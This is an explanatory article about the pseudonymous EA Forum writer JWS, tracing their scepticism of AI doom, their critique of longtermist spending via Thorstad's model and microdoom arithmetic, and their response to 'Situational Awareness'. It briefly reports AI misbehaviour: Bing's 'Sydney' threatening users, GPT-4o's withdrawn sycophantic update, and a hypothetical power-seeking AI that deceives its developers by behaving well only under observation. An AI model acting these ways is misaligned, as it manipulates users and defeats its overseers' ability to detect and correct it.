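# The EA Forum writer JWS on AI doom, effective altruism and "Situational Awareness"

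## Who is JWS, and what debate were they writing in?

JWS is the pseudonym of a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum. The forum is the main discussion site of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Mainly between 2023 and 2025, JWS argued there that predictions of near-certain catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) lack support, that EA gives the danger too much weight, and that people working on AI safety had sought political power on weak evidence. JWS was part of the movement and defended it for much of that time.

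Nearly everything known about JWS comes from their own posts. They wrote up their impressions of EA Global London, one of the movement's main conferences, in both 2023 and 2024, and repeatedly described themselves as an outsider to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the AI safety community lives. In a comment of 5 June 2024 on *JWS's Quick takes* (2023), the page that collects their short posts, they said that they worked on AI and machine learning in their day job, and added in a footnote that they had recently left it to try AI research. They named no employer and did not describe the research, so we have only their word for their technical experience. In an older version of their Forum profile, apparently from late 2024, they called themselves "Pro-pluralist, pro-bednet, anti-Bay EA". Bednets are insecticide-treated nets that protect against malaria, and are a popular EA donation.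 JWS had also pledged to give 10% of their income to charity.

### The movement and its vocabulary

EA began with questions about charity, such as how many lives a given donation saves. In 2023, JWS used an estimate from GiveWell, an organisation that evaluates charities, that saving one life costs around $5,000. EA's adherents sort their work into "cause areas", and the three biggest are global health and development, animal welfare, and AI safety, the attempt to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm.

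EA got from malaria to AI through longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. In August 2023 JWS broke the version held by the philosopher William MacAskill, one of EA's founders, into three claims: future people matter, there could be a great many of them, and what we do now could affect their lives in a morally significant way. JWS pointed out that only the first is a moral claim, while the other two are about how the world is and could turn out to be false.

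Longtermists usually combine these claims with expected value, the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, so the stakes include everyone who would otherwise have lived. If that would have been a vast number of people, even a very small cut in the probability of extinction has a higher expected value than a great many bednets.

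People in this debate often exchange estimates of p(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe. Forum users informally call someone who thinks such a catastrophe very likely a "doomer". Replying to JWS in June 2024, the Forum commenter David Mathers showed why low estimates can still matter. A 1% chance of killing the 8 billion people now alive means 80 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. Mathers suspected that the true figure was below 0.1%, and thought that people who called themselves sceptics while holding a p(doom) of 1% were making a major error.

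Much of the early thinking about AI risk came from the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong, centred on the Bay Area. They share people and funding with EA, but the two groups don't always get along. In June 2024, Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong and at the time also sat on an EA grantmaking fund, told another commenter under JWS's notes on EA Global London that he wished the EA community would "disband and disappear". JWS joined the exchange and suggested that Habryka resign from the fund. When JWS wrote disparagingly of "the Bay", they meant roughly the rationalists and the EA organisations and donors that shared the rationalists' view of AI.

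### How AI rose to the top of the list

In June 2024, JWS gave their impression of how AI rose to prominence within EA. They thought the movement's leaders had converged on the importance of AI risk, and many ordinary members had deferred to them without examining the arguments closely. JWS explicitly rejected the idea that this was a bait-and-switch, with leaders hiding a belief they had held all along. In August 2024, they pointed to 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice and recruits many people into EA. It had moved from global health and "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate) towards longtermism and existential risk, and in JWS's account the rest of EA followed.

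A few donors control much of the money in EA, so a change of mind among leaders had more effect. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which gave away the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna. In late 2024 the Forum held a donation election, in which users ranked charities on roughly a one-person, one-ballot basis. JWS concluded from the result that the wider community valued animal welfare much more than the major funders did, while still seeing merit in all three big cause areas. But the voters were self-selected, and the election measured preferences among charities, not budgets.

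JWS had somewhat firmer evidence on attention than on money. They had begun to analyse the Forum's own data, and in 2023 they had seen overall engagement fall and AI safety become more dominant in posts, comments and votes. Before looking at the 2024 numbers, they predicted that both trends would continue. None of these pieces gives a figure for AI's share of EA spending.

Two scandals shaped the mood in which JWS wrote. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried had been one of EA's most prominent donors, collapsed in November 2022. A year later OpenAI's board, two of whose members had ties to EA, abruptly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. He soon returned, but many people in the technology industry blamed EA for the firing.

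### The writings in order

Most of JWS's writing is in quick takes, which are short, informal posts meant for rough or early thoughts. Only JWS can start a thread on their quick takes page, but anyone can reply. JWS often warned that a post was rambling or unfinished. The format fits a little awkwardly with the Forum's ambitions. *What are we doing about the EA Forum* (2025), by the team that runs the site, lists qualities the Forum should aim for, including high standards of "epistemic legibility", which means that readers can see why a writer believes something.

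The pieces that matter most for JWS's case are these:

| Date | Piece | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2023 | Quick take on AI risk | A lowered estimate of existential risk from AI |
| 25 October 2023 | Quick take on longtermist spending | Whether most or all of it lacks justification |
| 4 June 2024 | Reflections on EA Global London | The power of the AI-centred, Bay Area wing of EA |
| 20 July 2024 | Quick take on Silicon Valley | The industry's political turn, and the AI safety movement's part in it |
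| 16 October 2024 | Quick take on Pascal's wager | What sceptics mean when they call AI risk arguments "Pascalian" |
| 7 May 2025 | *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline* (2025) | What happened to comparable movements after a scandal |
| Mid-2025 | *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"* | JWS's farewell |

Forum users vote posts up or down, and votes from established users count for more. By autumn 2024, the five critical quick takes in the table had scores between 13 and 64. JWS's highest-scoring quick take, at 102, was a list of light-hearted awards praising other contributors. The scores show that people read JWS but are a poor guide to whether they agreed. JWS complained more than once that they could learn nothing from votes without comments.

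JWS's views changed considerably over this period. In August 2023, two months before questioning longtermist spending, they were still defending longtermism against the common objection that future people do not exist and so cannot matter. JWS argued that a moral view that counts only people who exist "now" seems to need a universal present moment, which special relativity does not have, so the view conflicts with our best science. Michael St. Jules, another Forum user, answered that each person still has their own present to reason from. He added that if humanity dies out, the people who would have followed never exist at any time, so treating all times as equally real does not make them count morally. JWS called the reply great and said the most promising response to longtermism now seemed to be doubt about whether we can predictably affect the far future. That doubt became central to their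 later criticism.

In June 2024 JWS announced a longer treatment, tentatively titled "Against the overwhelming importance of AI x-risk reduction". It appeared as a sequence (the Forum's term for a linked series of posts) called *Against the overwhelming importance of AI Safety*. In the introduction, JWS borrows Mark Antony's line about coming to bury Caesar, but the thesis is more moderate than that suggests. JWS wrote that work on AI can be important, but they strongly doubted that AI was overwhelmingly the most important cause for EA, and they wanted grant money moved from AI safety to other causes. It is unclear how far the sequence got beyond the introduction. In late 2024 JWS said that developing and renaming it would be their focus for 2025, but their profile still listed it under the old name after they had begun describing themselves as on the way out of EA. Any assessment of JWS's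 views therefore has to rely mostly on their quick takes and comments.

### A critic from inside

In the note of 4 October 2023, JWS described existential risk from AI, over roughly fifty years or to the end of the century, as "low in absolute terms, but high enough to be concerned about". At that point they also defended EA against its critics in a separate sequence called "Criticism of EA Criticism", and several of their quick takes from 2023 urged the movement to defend itself more vigorously.

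JWS worried most about the attack from Émile Torres, a former EA participant who had become one of its harshest critics. Torres helped popularise the acronym TESCREAL, which groups EA and longtermism with transhumanism and several other movements as parts of one harmful ideology. On 5 November 2023 JWS argued that ignoring Torres had not worked for EA, because the label had spread among academics who might have been allies on AI policy. JWS feared the same would happen with Open Philanthropy, which some critics had begun to portray as a shadowy cabal.

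The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that any response would have prevented this, and said ignoring such attacks was a solid rule when "conflict drives clicks". The pseudonymous Forum writer titotal thought JWS had the cause wrong, and that researchers concerned with AI's present harms resented the existential-risk camp for real reasons, including its near-silence when Google pushed out the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. JWS conceded part of this, saying that backing Gebru at the time might have been a very easy way to show solidarity. Mathers had raised a different problem that June. He thought that some of what Torres quoted was misleading, but that some of it was what prominent EAs actually believed, and that no amount of rebuttal would make those beliefs sound acceptable to most people.

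During the OpenAI crisis, JWS wrote that they were scared, and that EA was "a force for making the world better" which the backlash might destroy. As late as August 2024, they criticised Benjamin Todd, a founder of 80,000 Hours, for social media posts that distanced him from the EA community. JWS argued that a leader who had shaped the movement ought to stay and fight for its ideas, since members with much less influence would bear the consequences of his leaving. Todd apologised for the posts, calling them off-hand and unconstructive, and deleted them. By the end of that year, though, JWS was saying that their own views had started to diverge from "EA Orthodoxy" and that they were no longer sure they would make a good defender.

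### Decline and departure

In *5 Historical Case Studies for an EA in Decline*, JWS looked for movements that had started among an intellectual elite, gained influence by persuasion, suffered a partly self-inflicted scandal, and then entered a period of disillusionment. They chose New Atheism, the Saint-Simonians of 1820s and 1830s France, the American Technocracy movement of the 1930s, Frank Buchman's Moral Re-Armament, and the early Quakers. Only the Quakers recovered, and JWS admitted that they were the worst match for EA. Judging by these cases, JWS thought EA's most likely future was "gradual evaporation", in which institutions survive for years while money and members drift away. JWS also drew a warning for AI safety from the Technocrats, who lost credibility by repeatedly predicting a collapse of the price system that never came. Ollie, a commenter involved in running EA events, objected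 that JWS had barely defended the claim that EA was declining, and noted that EA Global London 2025 was on course to be the largest EA conference ever. JWS replied that they had deliberately assumed decline in order to ask what history suggests would follow. They rewrote the introduction to make this clearer and offered some evidence of decline from memory, such as prominent people leaving and Forum engagement falling after FTX. Even if EA is declining, the cases are weak evidence about whether it will recover, because there are only five and JWS had searched for movements that rose and fell.

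In a footnote to that post, JWS admits to being among the people drifting away. Within months they published *On Stepping away from the Forum and "EA"*, in which they said they would stop posting "for the foreseeable future". Its exact date is uncertain, but JWS mentions the May 2025 post as already finished and writes that EA's enemies had defined the movement for about two and a half years. Counting from the fall of FTX, that points to mid-2025. Some of their reasons for leaving were philosophical, including a rejection of the idea that morality is about maximising the good. Their personal reasons were that they no longer knew what "EA" meant, their friends had nothing to do with it, and for about six months taking part had not made them happy, often because they saw criticisms of EA go unanswered.

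JWS wrote in the same note that they had become more involved in AI safety professionally, and that their views were unorthodox there too. They left their account open and intended to keep giving under the 10% pledge. By November 2026 no newer quick take by JWS had come to light, and there is no public sign of what they thought of the year and a half of AI progress since they left.

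## Why did JWS doubt near-certain doom, and how did they answer "Situational Awareness"?

On 4 October, JWS (2023) wrote that their view of existential risk from AI had "changed quite a lot this year". They had started from "Deep Uncertainty" and now thought the risk was low, though still worth worrying about. Their estimates were moving towards those of the superforecasters in a recent tournament, but JWS doubted that exact probabilities meant much here. They rejected only very high estimates, finding a p(doom) above roughly 90% implausible on current evidence unless the person holding it had "private insight". They also called the risk of extinction or catastrophe from AI this century "unjustifiably high".

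Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 of them and 80 experts for the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, and reported the results in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023). The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and about a 2.1% chance that it would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The AI experts' medians were 3% and 12%.

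JWS never gave their own figure. In a reply on 5 October, they suggested that AI might be a bigger existential risk than climate change by something like "5% v 1% or 1% v 0.01%". The numbers were illustrations, but both pairs put AI well above the superforecasters' median for extinction. David Mathers later warned that 1% is not a low chance of killing everyone, and his warning would apply to JWS too.

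### Warning shots and public reaction

JWS thought the most likely AI disaster was one in which a company released a powerful system too early and then withdrew it. Their example was "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in February 2023 produced declarations of love for a journalist and threats against other users until Microsoft restricted it. JWS noted in a footnote that Sydney had done no catastrophic harm. They worried that commercial pressure could lead a company to release a more capable system too early. But they did not believe that humanity would get "no warning shots", where a warning shot is a failure that causes alarm while there is still time to respond.

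JWS thought most predictions of doom left out this response. Some assume a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities jump so suddenly that nobody sees a smaller failure first. Others assume that companies and states will keep competing even when they can see the danger, a trap that rationalists call "Moloch". JWS thought the events of 2023 counted against the second assumption. Politicians and the public had taken up the issue faster than the AI risk community had expected, and voters disliked the idea of large corporations building, without oversight, powerful models that nobody understood.

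JWS also thought the community had been wrong to restrict the discussion to people it considered clever enough. JWS saw the same attitude behind the "pivotal act", a plan in which whoever first builds a powerful, controllable AI uses it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. JWS reasoned that if cooperation now looked more likely than it had in January, estimates of the chance of doom should fall, unless work on making AI safe had worsened by even more.

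This is a good argument against a p(doom) of 90% or more, because anyone that confident has to rule out nearly every sequence of events in which people notice a problem and fix it. The argument is much weaker support for a low p(doom). A year of speeches and polls shows that people were paying attention, but not that they would regulate well. A warning shot also requires a failure that people can see, and there might not be one if an AI behaved well under observation and badly afterwards. JWS mentioned this possibility, a "malicious power-seeker" that deceives its developers, but considered it less important than other dangers and didn't argue for that view.

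JWS put political institutions and conflict between great powers first among the dangers. They also doubted that anyone could cleanly separate AI risk from other man-made risks, since AI might make nuclear war, engineered pandemics or climate change worse. Chris Leong, another Forum user, was surprised to see climate change on the list, and JWS admitted that they had simply been listing existential risks. JWS did not address the tension between relying on governments to respond sensibly to AI and naming governments and their rivalries as the main problem. A state alarmed about AI may regulate it or try to build it before its rivals do.

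### Doubts about capability

The note's other arguments are mostly about what AI systems would be able to do. JWS borrowed titotal's prediction that early artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, would be a "buggy mess". Such a system might be better than people in important ways and still fail at something as hard as taking over the world, particularly on its first attempt. JWS wrote that to think otherwise, one has to assume "god-like capability" from the start. The argument is stronger against scenarios in which a single system makes a single attempt than against those in which many systems improve over several years.

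JWS also expected progress to slow. They thought the industry was adding computing power and data to one kind of model for as long as that worked, and neglecting designs that might be far more efficient. In November 2023 they wrote in passing that they doubted "scaling LLMs is actually a route to existential doom". LLMs are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT.

JWS's main evidence was ARC, a set of visual puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of grids, and in every pair the same unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and scores nothing unless the whole answer is right. Most people find the puzzles easy, but the best models of 2023 did badly despite training on trillions of words. JWS took this as a sign that the models could not form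 and test new ideas from a few examples.

JWS regarded creativity and explanation as essential to science, so they could not picture what automating science would involve. They were particularly sceptical of Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, who had modelled how quickly AI might go from doing some human work to doing all of it. JWS attributed to him a forecast of a 1,000-fold gain in capability within a year and asked what such a number could measure. Mo Putera, who had read Davidson's report, replied that he did not remember the claim and could not find it. He added that Davidson distinguishes how fast AI's abilities grow from how fast AI changes the world, and generally expects the second to be slower. JWS did not answer in the thread. Even if JWS was wrong about the forecast, their broader doubt did not depend on it. In June 2024 they also rejected Davidson's model because it assumes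 that AGI will come from improving and scaling up existing methods, which they found implausible.

One argument in the note does not depend on AI being weak. JWS observed that progress in AI safety had at least loosely tracked progress in capability, and agreed with the researcher Nora Belrose that a purely theoretical approach to safety had not worked well. On this view, researchers learn to control advanced systems largely by working with them. Even if that is right, a loose correlation does not show that safety improves fast enough to keep up with capability.

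### What "Situational Awareness" claimed

Eight months after the note, on 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published "Situational Awareness", a book-length essay series that is the best-known case for the opposite view of AI's capabilities. He had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. The series starts from two trends. The computing power used to train the best models had been growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were getting roughly three times as much out of the same hardware each year. Together these trends multiplied "effective compute" by about ten each year. Aschenbrenner argued that by 2027 this would produce another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compared to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student. He also expected gains from giving models tools and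 more time to think.

The result would be AGI by about 2027, which *Summary of Situational Awareness*, an unofficial digest on the Forum, describes as "remote jobs being completely automatable". People can do AI research remotely, so companies could then run huge numbers of automated AI researchers at once. Aschenbrenner expected these to make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less and to produce systems far more intelligent than any human. Whoever had those systems would gain a decisive military advantage. He therefore wanted the United States to protect its laboratories from Chinese espionage, and he predicted that the government would be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

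### What JWS said about it

JWS does not appear to have written a full reply to the essay. They mentioned it in a comment on 5 June 2024, the day after it came out, while answering replies to their notes on EA Global London. They wrote that the Bay Area seemed convinced that AI was "the only game in town", and that Aschenbrenner's essay "seems to validate this". In that remark, JWS was describing the community Aschenbrenner came from and did not assess his forecast.

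The Forum user Phib replied the next day that people in the Bay Area might be right. Phib argued that AI progress had outpaced the predictions of both superforecasters and insiders, that experts now expected transformative AI much sooner, and that investors were preparing to spend enormous sums to continue that progress. Phib admitted that nobody could be sure the trend would hold. JWS had asked Phib to explain their view, but the exchange ended there.

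JWS (2024) came closest to answering Aschenbrenner's argument in *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, a long post of 16 June 2024. The post reviews an interview in which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel pressed Chollet on whether larger language models would lead to AGI. It disputes the step from rising trend lines to general intelligence, which "Situational Awareness" depends on most. JWS said they were sceptical of short timelines, and added that they "might very well be wrong".

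The disagreement is about what intelligence is. Chollet separates skill, or doing well at a particular task, from intelligence, the ability to master an unfamiliar task quickly from very little data. In his view, language models acquire many skills by absorbing examples. Once training ends, their internal settings are fixed, and a user's prompt does not change them. Chollet accepted that such a system might automate many jobs, perhaps even most of them, as long as the work stayed much the same. But the world keeps changing in ways that no training data can cover, so he thought AGI would need to combine language models with a search through possible programs.

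Patel suggested that creativity might just be very sophisticated pattern-matching, and that bigger models would generalise better. He pointed out that Google's Gemini 1.5 could translate Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. Chollet didn't believe that this showed real generalisation, because a model with that ability ought to find ARC easy. JWS was unsure who had won this exchange but sided with Chollet on nearly everything else. JWS was strongly influenced by the physicist David Deutsch, who sees explanation as central to the growth of knowledge. They thought that researchers who believed in scaling had wrongly assumed that deliberate reasoning would be the easy part to add. Even if Patel was right about jobs, JWS thought the result was more likely to be "economic disruption" than an existential catastrophe.

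JWS also explained why good scores on other tests had not persuaded them. They drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who argued that scientists protect a theory's central claim by giving up the assumptions around it. Since models did well on standard exams and terribly on ARC, JWS concluded that the exams were a poor measure of progress towards AGI, and kept the claim that current methods would not reach it. That was a reasonable reading in June 2024. But a sceptic can say the same about any test once models pass it, and JWS did not name a result that would change their mind. Chollet did say what he would look for, which was a model that adapts as it goes and does something truly new.

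JWS returned to Aschenbrenner's essay in November 2024, after a US congressional commission called for a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Ben West, in *Ben_West's Quick takes* (begun in 2021), treated the essay as a sign that powerful people now listened to EA. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit replied that the essay might have done enough damage to make EA's overall impact negative. JWS objected to calling the essay EA's work. Aschenbrenner had worked for FTX's charitable fund and shared many EA beliefs about AI, but he now ran an AGI investment firm and did not seem to call himself an EA any more. Many EAs had also criticised the essay, and JWS pointed to a critique by Gideon Futerman.

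Mathers thought Aschenbrenner was clearly an EA, or had been until very recently, but that this did not make EAs responsible for everything he did. He also asked how anyone knew the essay had influenced the commission, since the commission's report did not name Aschenbrenner. Oliver Habryka had heard rumours that senior people in EA-linked policy circles largely agreed with the essay about China, but he thought the rumours only about 50% likely to be true. West said he had not meant to settle who counts as an EA.

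In the same thread JWS suggested that the essay had spread so widely because "the promise many people see in powerful AI is power itself". That fits the fear of great-power conflict in the 2023 note, but JWS did not develop it into a criticism of a race with China. Other writers addressed the forecast directly. In *AI Timelines and National Security*, for example, Kannegieter (2024) questioned the assumptions behind the 2027 date.

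### How the forecasts have held up

In the June 2024 post, JWS expected events to settle "the most extreme hypotheses either way within the next few years". AI systems scored well on ARC much sooner than that. The day after the post appeared, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that he had solved half of a public set of the puzzles. He had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples. JWS praised the work. In December 2024, Chollet announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that OpenAI's o3 model had scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with far more computing power. In the interview, he had said that average people score about 85%.

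A defender of JWS could reply that these systems did not succeed through size alone. Greenblatt's method searched through programs, much as Chollet had recommended, and newer models use a lot of computation to reason about each problem. So JWS may well have been right about the narrow claim that making the language models of 2023 larger would not be enough. But this is a weak defence, because JWS used that claim to argue against short timelines, and the missing pieces turned out to be far easier to add than JWS expected.

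Later results have also weakened JWS's doubts about AI's ability to do science. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. Two months earlier, *AlphaEvolve* (2025) described a Google DeepMind system that uses language models to write programs, tests them and builds on the best ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method. It also sped up part of the software that trains Google's Gemini models, so AI was already doing a little AI research. But AlphaEvolve only works on problems where a computer can score every attempt, which excludes much of what JWS meant by explanation.

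Aschenbrenner's forecast looks much better than JWS's scepticism about it, though his main predictions are not yet due. He was right that models would gain a lot from more time to think, and OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, three months after the essay. AGI by 2027 now seems possible but far from certain, since OpenAI's own target for an automated AI researcher is March 2028. Nobody has yet tested his claim that superintelligence would follow within about a year of AGI.

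The superforecasters whose views JWS was moving towards also underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute scored the tournament's short-term questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, compared with 24.6% for the experts. But people's accuracy on the short-term questions had little relation to how much existential risk they expected. The superforecasters' poor record on AI benchmarks is a reason to trust their 0.38% figure less, but it does not show that the true figure is near 90%.

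JWS's own estimate needs a similar correction. Some of their confidence rested on AI remaining too limited to be very dangerous, and that reason is now much weaker. Their argument about warning shots has held up better. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and went along with harmful ideas. OpenAI later said in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it would treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch. This is a small example of the sequence JWS predicted, in which a visible failure leads to a withdrawal and then to stricter rules. But users spotted this failure almost at once, and OpenAI lost little by fixing it, so it is weak evidence about failures that nobody notices or about whether rival governments would stop.

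## Does effective altruism give AI risk too much weight?

On 25 October 2023, three weeks after lowering their estimate of existential risk from AI, JWS asked on the Forum, "Is most/all longtermist spending unjustified?" They looked for a longtermist organisation that could show, from stated assumptions and data, that its work was at least as cost-effective as saving a life for about $5,000, GiveWell's figure, but could not find one. They found posts calculating the value of cutting existential risk by 1% or so, but almost no evidence that any project was likely to do it.

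JWS then applied the argument to pessimists, saying that anyone who follows expected value and thinks AI doom is likely and almost impossible to prevent should earn to give for global health instead. By this logic, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley group known for its pessimism about AI, should switch from AI to global health. JWS expected some longtermists to answer that they take expected values seriously but not literally. JWS thought that was fair, but said those longtermists could then no longer claim that their causes overwhelmingly beat all others, and that EA should support a wide variety of ways of doing good. A day later, JWS added that the post was more combative than they had intended, that it came from a "crisis of faith", and that they had been hoping for reassurance.

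### Why a higher risk does not make prevention more valuable

Much of the discussion that followed relied on a model by the philosopher David Thorstad. His *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) extended earlier work by Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. In the model, every century of human existence has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. If people survive this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v + v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v/r. At a risk of 20% per century, this equals the value of five centuries.

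Now suppose a project removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. The chance of surviving this century rises by f × r, so the project is worth:

(f × r) × (v/r) = f × v

Halving the risk is worth half a century of human life whether the risk is 20% or 2%. A higher risk gives the project more danger to remove but also shortens the future it protects, and these effects cancel out. If the project instead removes a single percentage point of risk, it is worth less when the risk is higher. It is worth a twentieth of a century if the risk is 20%, and half a century if the risk is 2%.

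Thorstad also considered a case in which each century's value grows with the square of the time elapsed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth almost 50,000 times as much as the present century if the risk is 0.2%, but only 4.5 times as much if it is 20%. He concluded that people who think extinction is likely cannot use that belief to argue that preventing it has astronomical value.

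Even so, a value far from astronomical can be enormous by a charity's standards. If a century contains 8 billion lives, removing 1% of this century's risk is worth 80 million lives, and saving that many at GiveWell's price would cost $400 billion. So Thorstad's simple model does not show that AI safety is a worse use of money than bednets. The comparison depends on how much risk a given sum removes.

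### What a microdoom is worth

The Forum user Larks replied to JWS with a calculation based on Thorstad's own figures. It uses the microdoom, a one-in-a-million absolute reduction in the probability of existential catastrophe. It also uses what Thorstad, following the astronomer Carl Sagan, calls the "time of perils", the idea that risk is high now but will fall to a low level if humanity gets through the next few centuries.

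If the risk of extinction is 20% this century, 20% next century and 0.1% per century after that, people who survive the first two centuries can expect about 1,000 more. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, raises the chance of surviving both from 64% to 65.6%. An increase of 1.6 percentage points in the chance of 1,000 centuries is worth about 16 centuries.

Larks counted each century as 8 billion lives of 100 years, for a total of 128 billion. The cut of two percentage points is 20,000 microdooms, so each microdoom is worth 6.4 million lives. At $5,000 a life, a microdoom would be worth up to $32 billion, and Larks thought microdooms were available for less.

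JWS could not find these numbers in the paper, and Larks pointed them to a table that does give 16 centuries. Thorstad's text next to the table gives 160 for the same case, as does the later version of the paper, *High risk, low reward*. That appears to be a slip, because his formula gives 16, and 160 is the table's value for a later risk of 0.01%. Larks used the right figure. But the result depends heavily on the assumptions, as repeating the arithmetic for other entries in Thorstad's table shows:

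| Length of the dangerous period | Risk per century afterwards | Lives per microdoom | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 0.01% | 64 million | $320 billion |
| 2 centuries | 0.1% | 6.4 million | $32 billion |
| 2 centuries | 1% | 640,000 | $3.2 billion |
| 10 centuries | 0.1% | 1.1 million | $5.6 billion |
| 50 centuries | 0.1% | 40,000 | $200 million |

Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short. He finds the hope that humanity will grow wiser too vague to support a large fall in risk. A 2020 paper by Leopold Aschenbrenner, written four years before "Situational Awareness", argues that richer societies will spend more on safety until existential risk falls towards zero. Thorstad calls this probably the best argument available. But Aschenbrenner's model ties risk to consumption, while most pessimists fear new technology. The model also assumes that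 societies spend sensibly on safety. Settling other planets would help against asteroids, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop an AI able to take control of the Earth.

In a footnote, Thorstad sets aside the argument that matters most here, that advanced AI might itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. Someone who expects AI either to kill everyone or to make the world much safer has a reason, which his paper does not address, to believe in a short time of perils. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* objects more generally that one can keep the value of prevention modest only by being almost certain that risk will never fall close to zero. Even a 10% chance that Larks's assumptions are right would make a microdoom worth at least $3.2 billion in expectation.

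### How would anyone know?

In a reply on 26 October 2023, JWS did not dispute the arithmetic but asked how anyone would know that they had bought a microdoom. Their example was Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, who had suggested that responsible scaling policies might cut AI risk tenfold. These policies are companies' commitments to add safeguards as their models become more capable. JWS asked how Christiano had arrived at that number, whether the cut would last a decade, a century or for ever, and how anybody could know that risk would be low centuries from now.

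The point about lasting effects is partly mistaken. In Thorstad's model, a project only has to reduce this century's risk, and the calculation already allows for humanity dying out in the next. But the low risk afterwards is an assumption, and most of the $32 billion depends on it.

If longtermist funders had worked out their own answers, JWS also wanted to see what they assumed about later risk, population growth and space settlement, and how they would learn if they were wrong. Otherwise, JWS feared, longtermist EA would be like any other movement that funds whatever seems good to it, when EA was supposed to be about what "actually" does good.

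This is JWS's best argument about spending. Researchers can test bednets by comparing deaths in villages with and without them, but nobody can observe a one-in-a-million fall in the chance of extinction, so any estimate of what a microdoom costs comes mostly from judgement. A year later, Michael St. Jules put the effect of almost any individual working on AI safety at about 50 microdooms "or less". At 50, such a career would do far more good than almost anyone could do by donating to GiveWell's charities, but "or less" also includes effects close to zero.

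The case for funding AI safety doesn't depend on the far future, though. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now, a microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation, so at GiveWell's price of about $5,000 per life it is worth up to $40 million. A donor with $1 million can save about 200 lives at that price. To do as well by preventing extinction, the same money has to lower the probability by one in 40 million. Even a pessimist could believe that some AI safety work achieves such a small reduction. Thorstad concedes that his argument does little against projects that are worth funding for the sake of people alive today. JWS can still say that nobody has shown which AI safety projects are this cost-effective.

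JWS's advice to the pessimists is less convincing. When another commenter suggested that nothing else matters if doom is near, JWS replied that a high risk of extinction works like a discount on the future, so it may be better to improve life in the present. They compared this to giving morphine instead of a risky treatment to a patient with terminal cancer. *High risk, low reward* shows when such reasoning works. Someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a single weekend should try hard to survive until Monday. Someone who faces the same daily risk for a whole year will almost certainly die, and does better to enjoy the time left. JWS's advice suits the second person, but many people who expect AI doom think humanity is like the first.

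The alternative JWS proposed also has a problem. GiveWell's top charities mostly save young children, and most of the benefit lies in the decades those children go on to live. If AI is about to kill everyone, the children will not get those decades, so a true fatalist should prefer relieving pain today to saving lives. Someone who is sure that no work on AI can help has no reason to fund it, but that follows directly from the belief and does not require a model.

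### Cluelessness and the farewell note

By the time JWS left the Forum in 2025, their objections went well beyond missing calculations. In the farewell note, they called themselves a virtue ethicist, someone who judges actions by what a person of good character would do rather than by adding up consequences. They believed they owed special duties to the people close to them, and they did not think expected value was the only or best way for people or institutions to make decisions. They were also a pluralist, believing that there are many kinds of good. In a footnote, they compared EA to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns the universe into paperclips, arguing that anyone who maximises a single fixed definition of the good will eventually fill the universe with that one thing.

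These are good reasons for JWS not to call themselves an EA, but they have much less bearing on how EA should divide its money. A virtue ethicist can still think it urgent to stop something that might kill everyone, including their own family and friends. And pluralism supports funding several causes but doesn't determine how much each should get.

Cluelessness, the claim that we cannot tell whether an action's long-run effects are good or bad overall, bears more directly on AI. JWS wrote that cluelessness and "Knightian uncertainty" (uncertainty too deep to express in probabilities) defeat most of the cases for longtermism in practice. JWS did not set out the argument in the note. One commenter did not see cluelessness as a decisive objection, so they asked where to find a short version of the argument.

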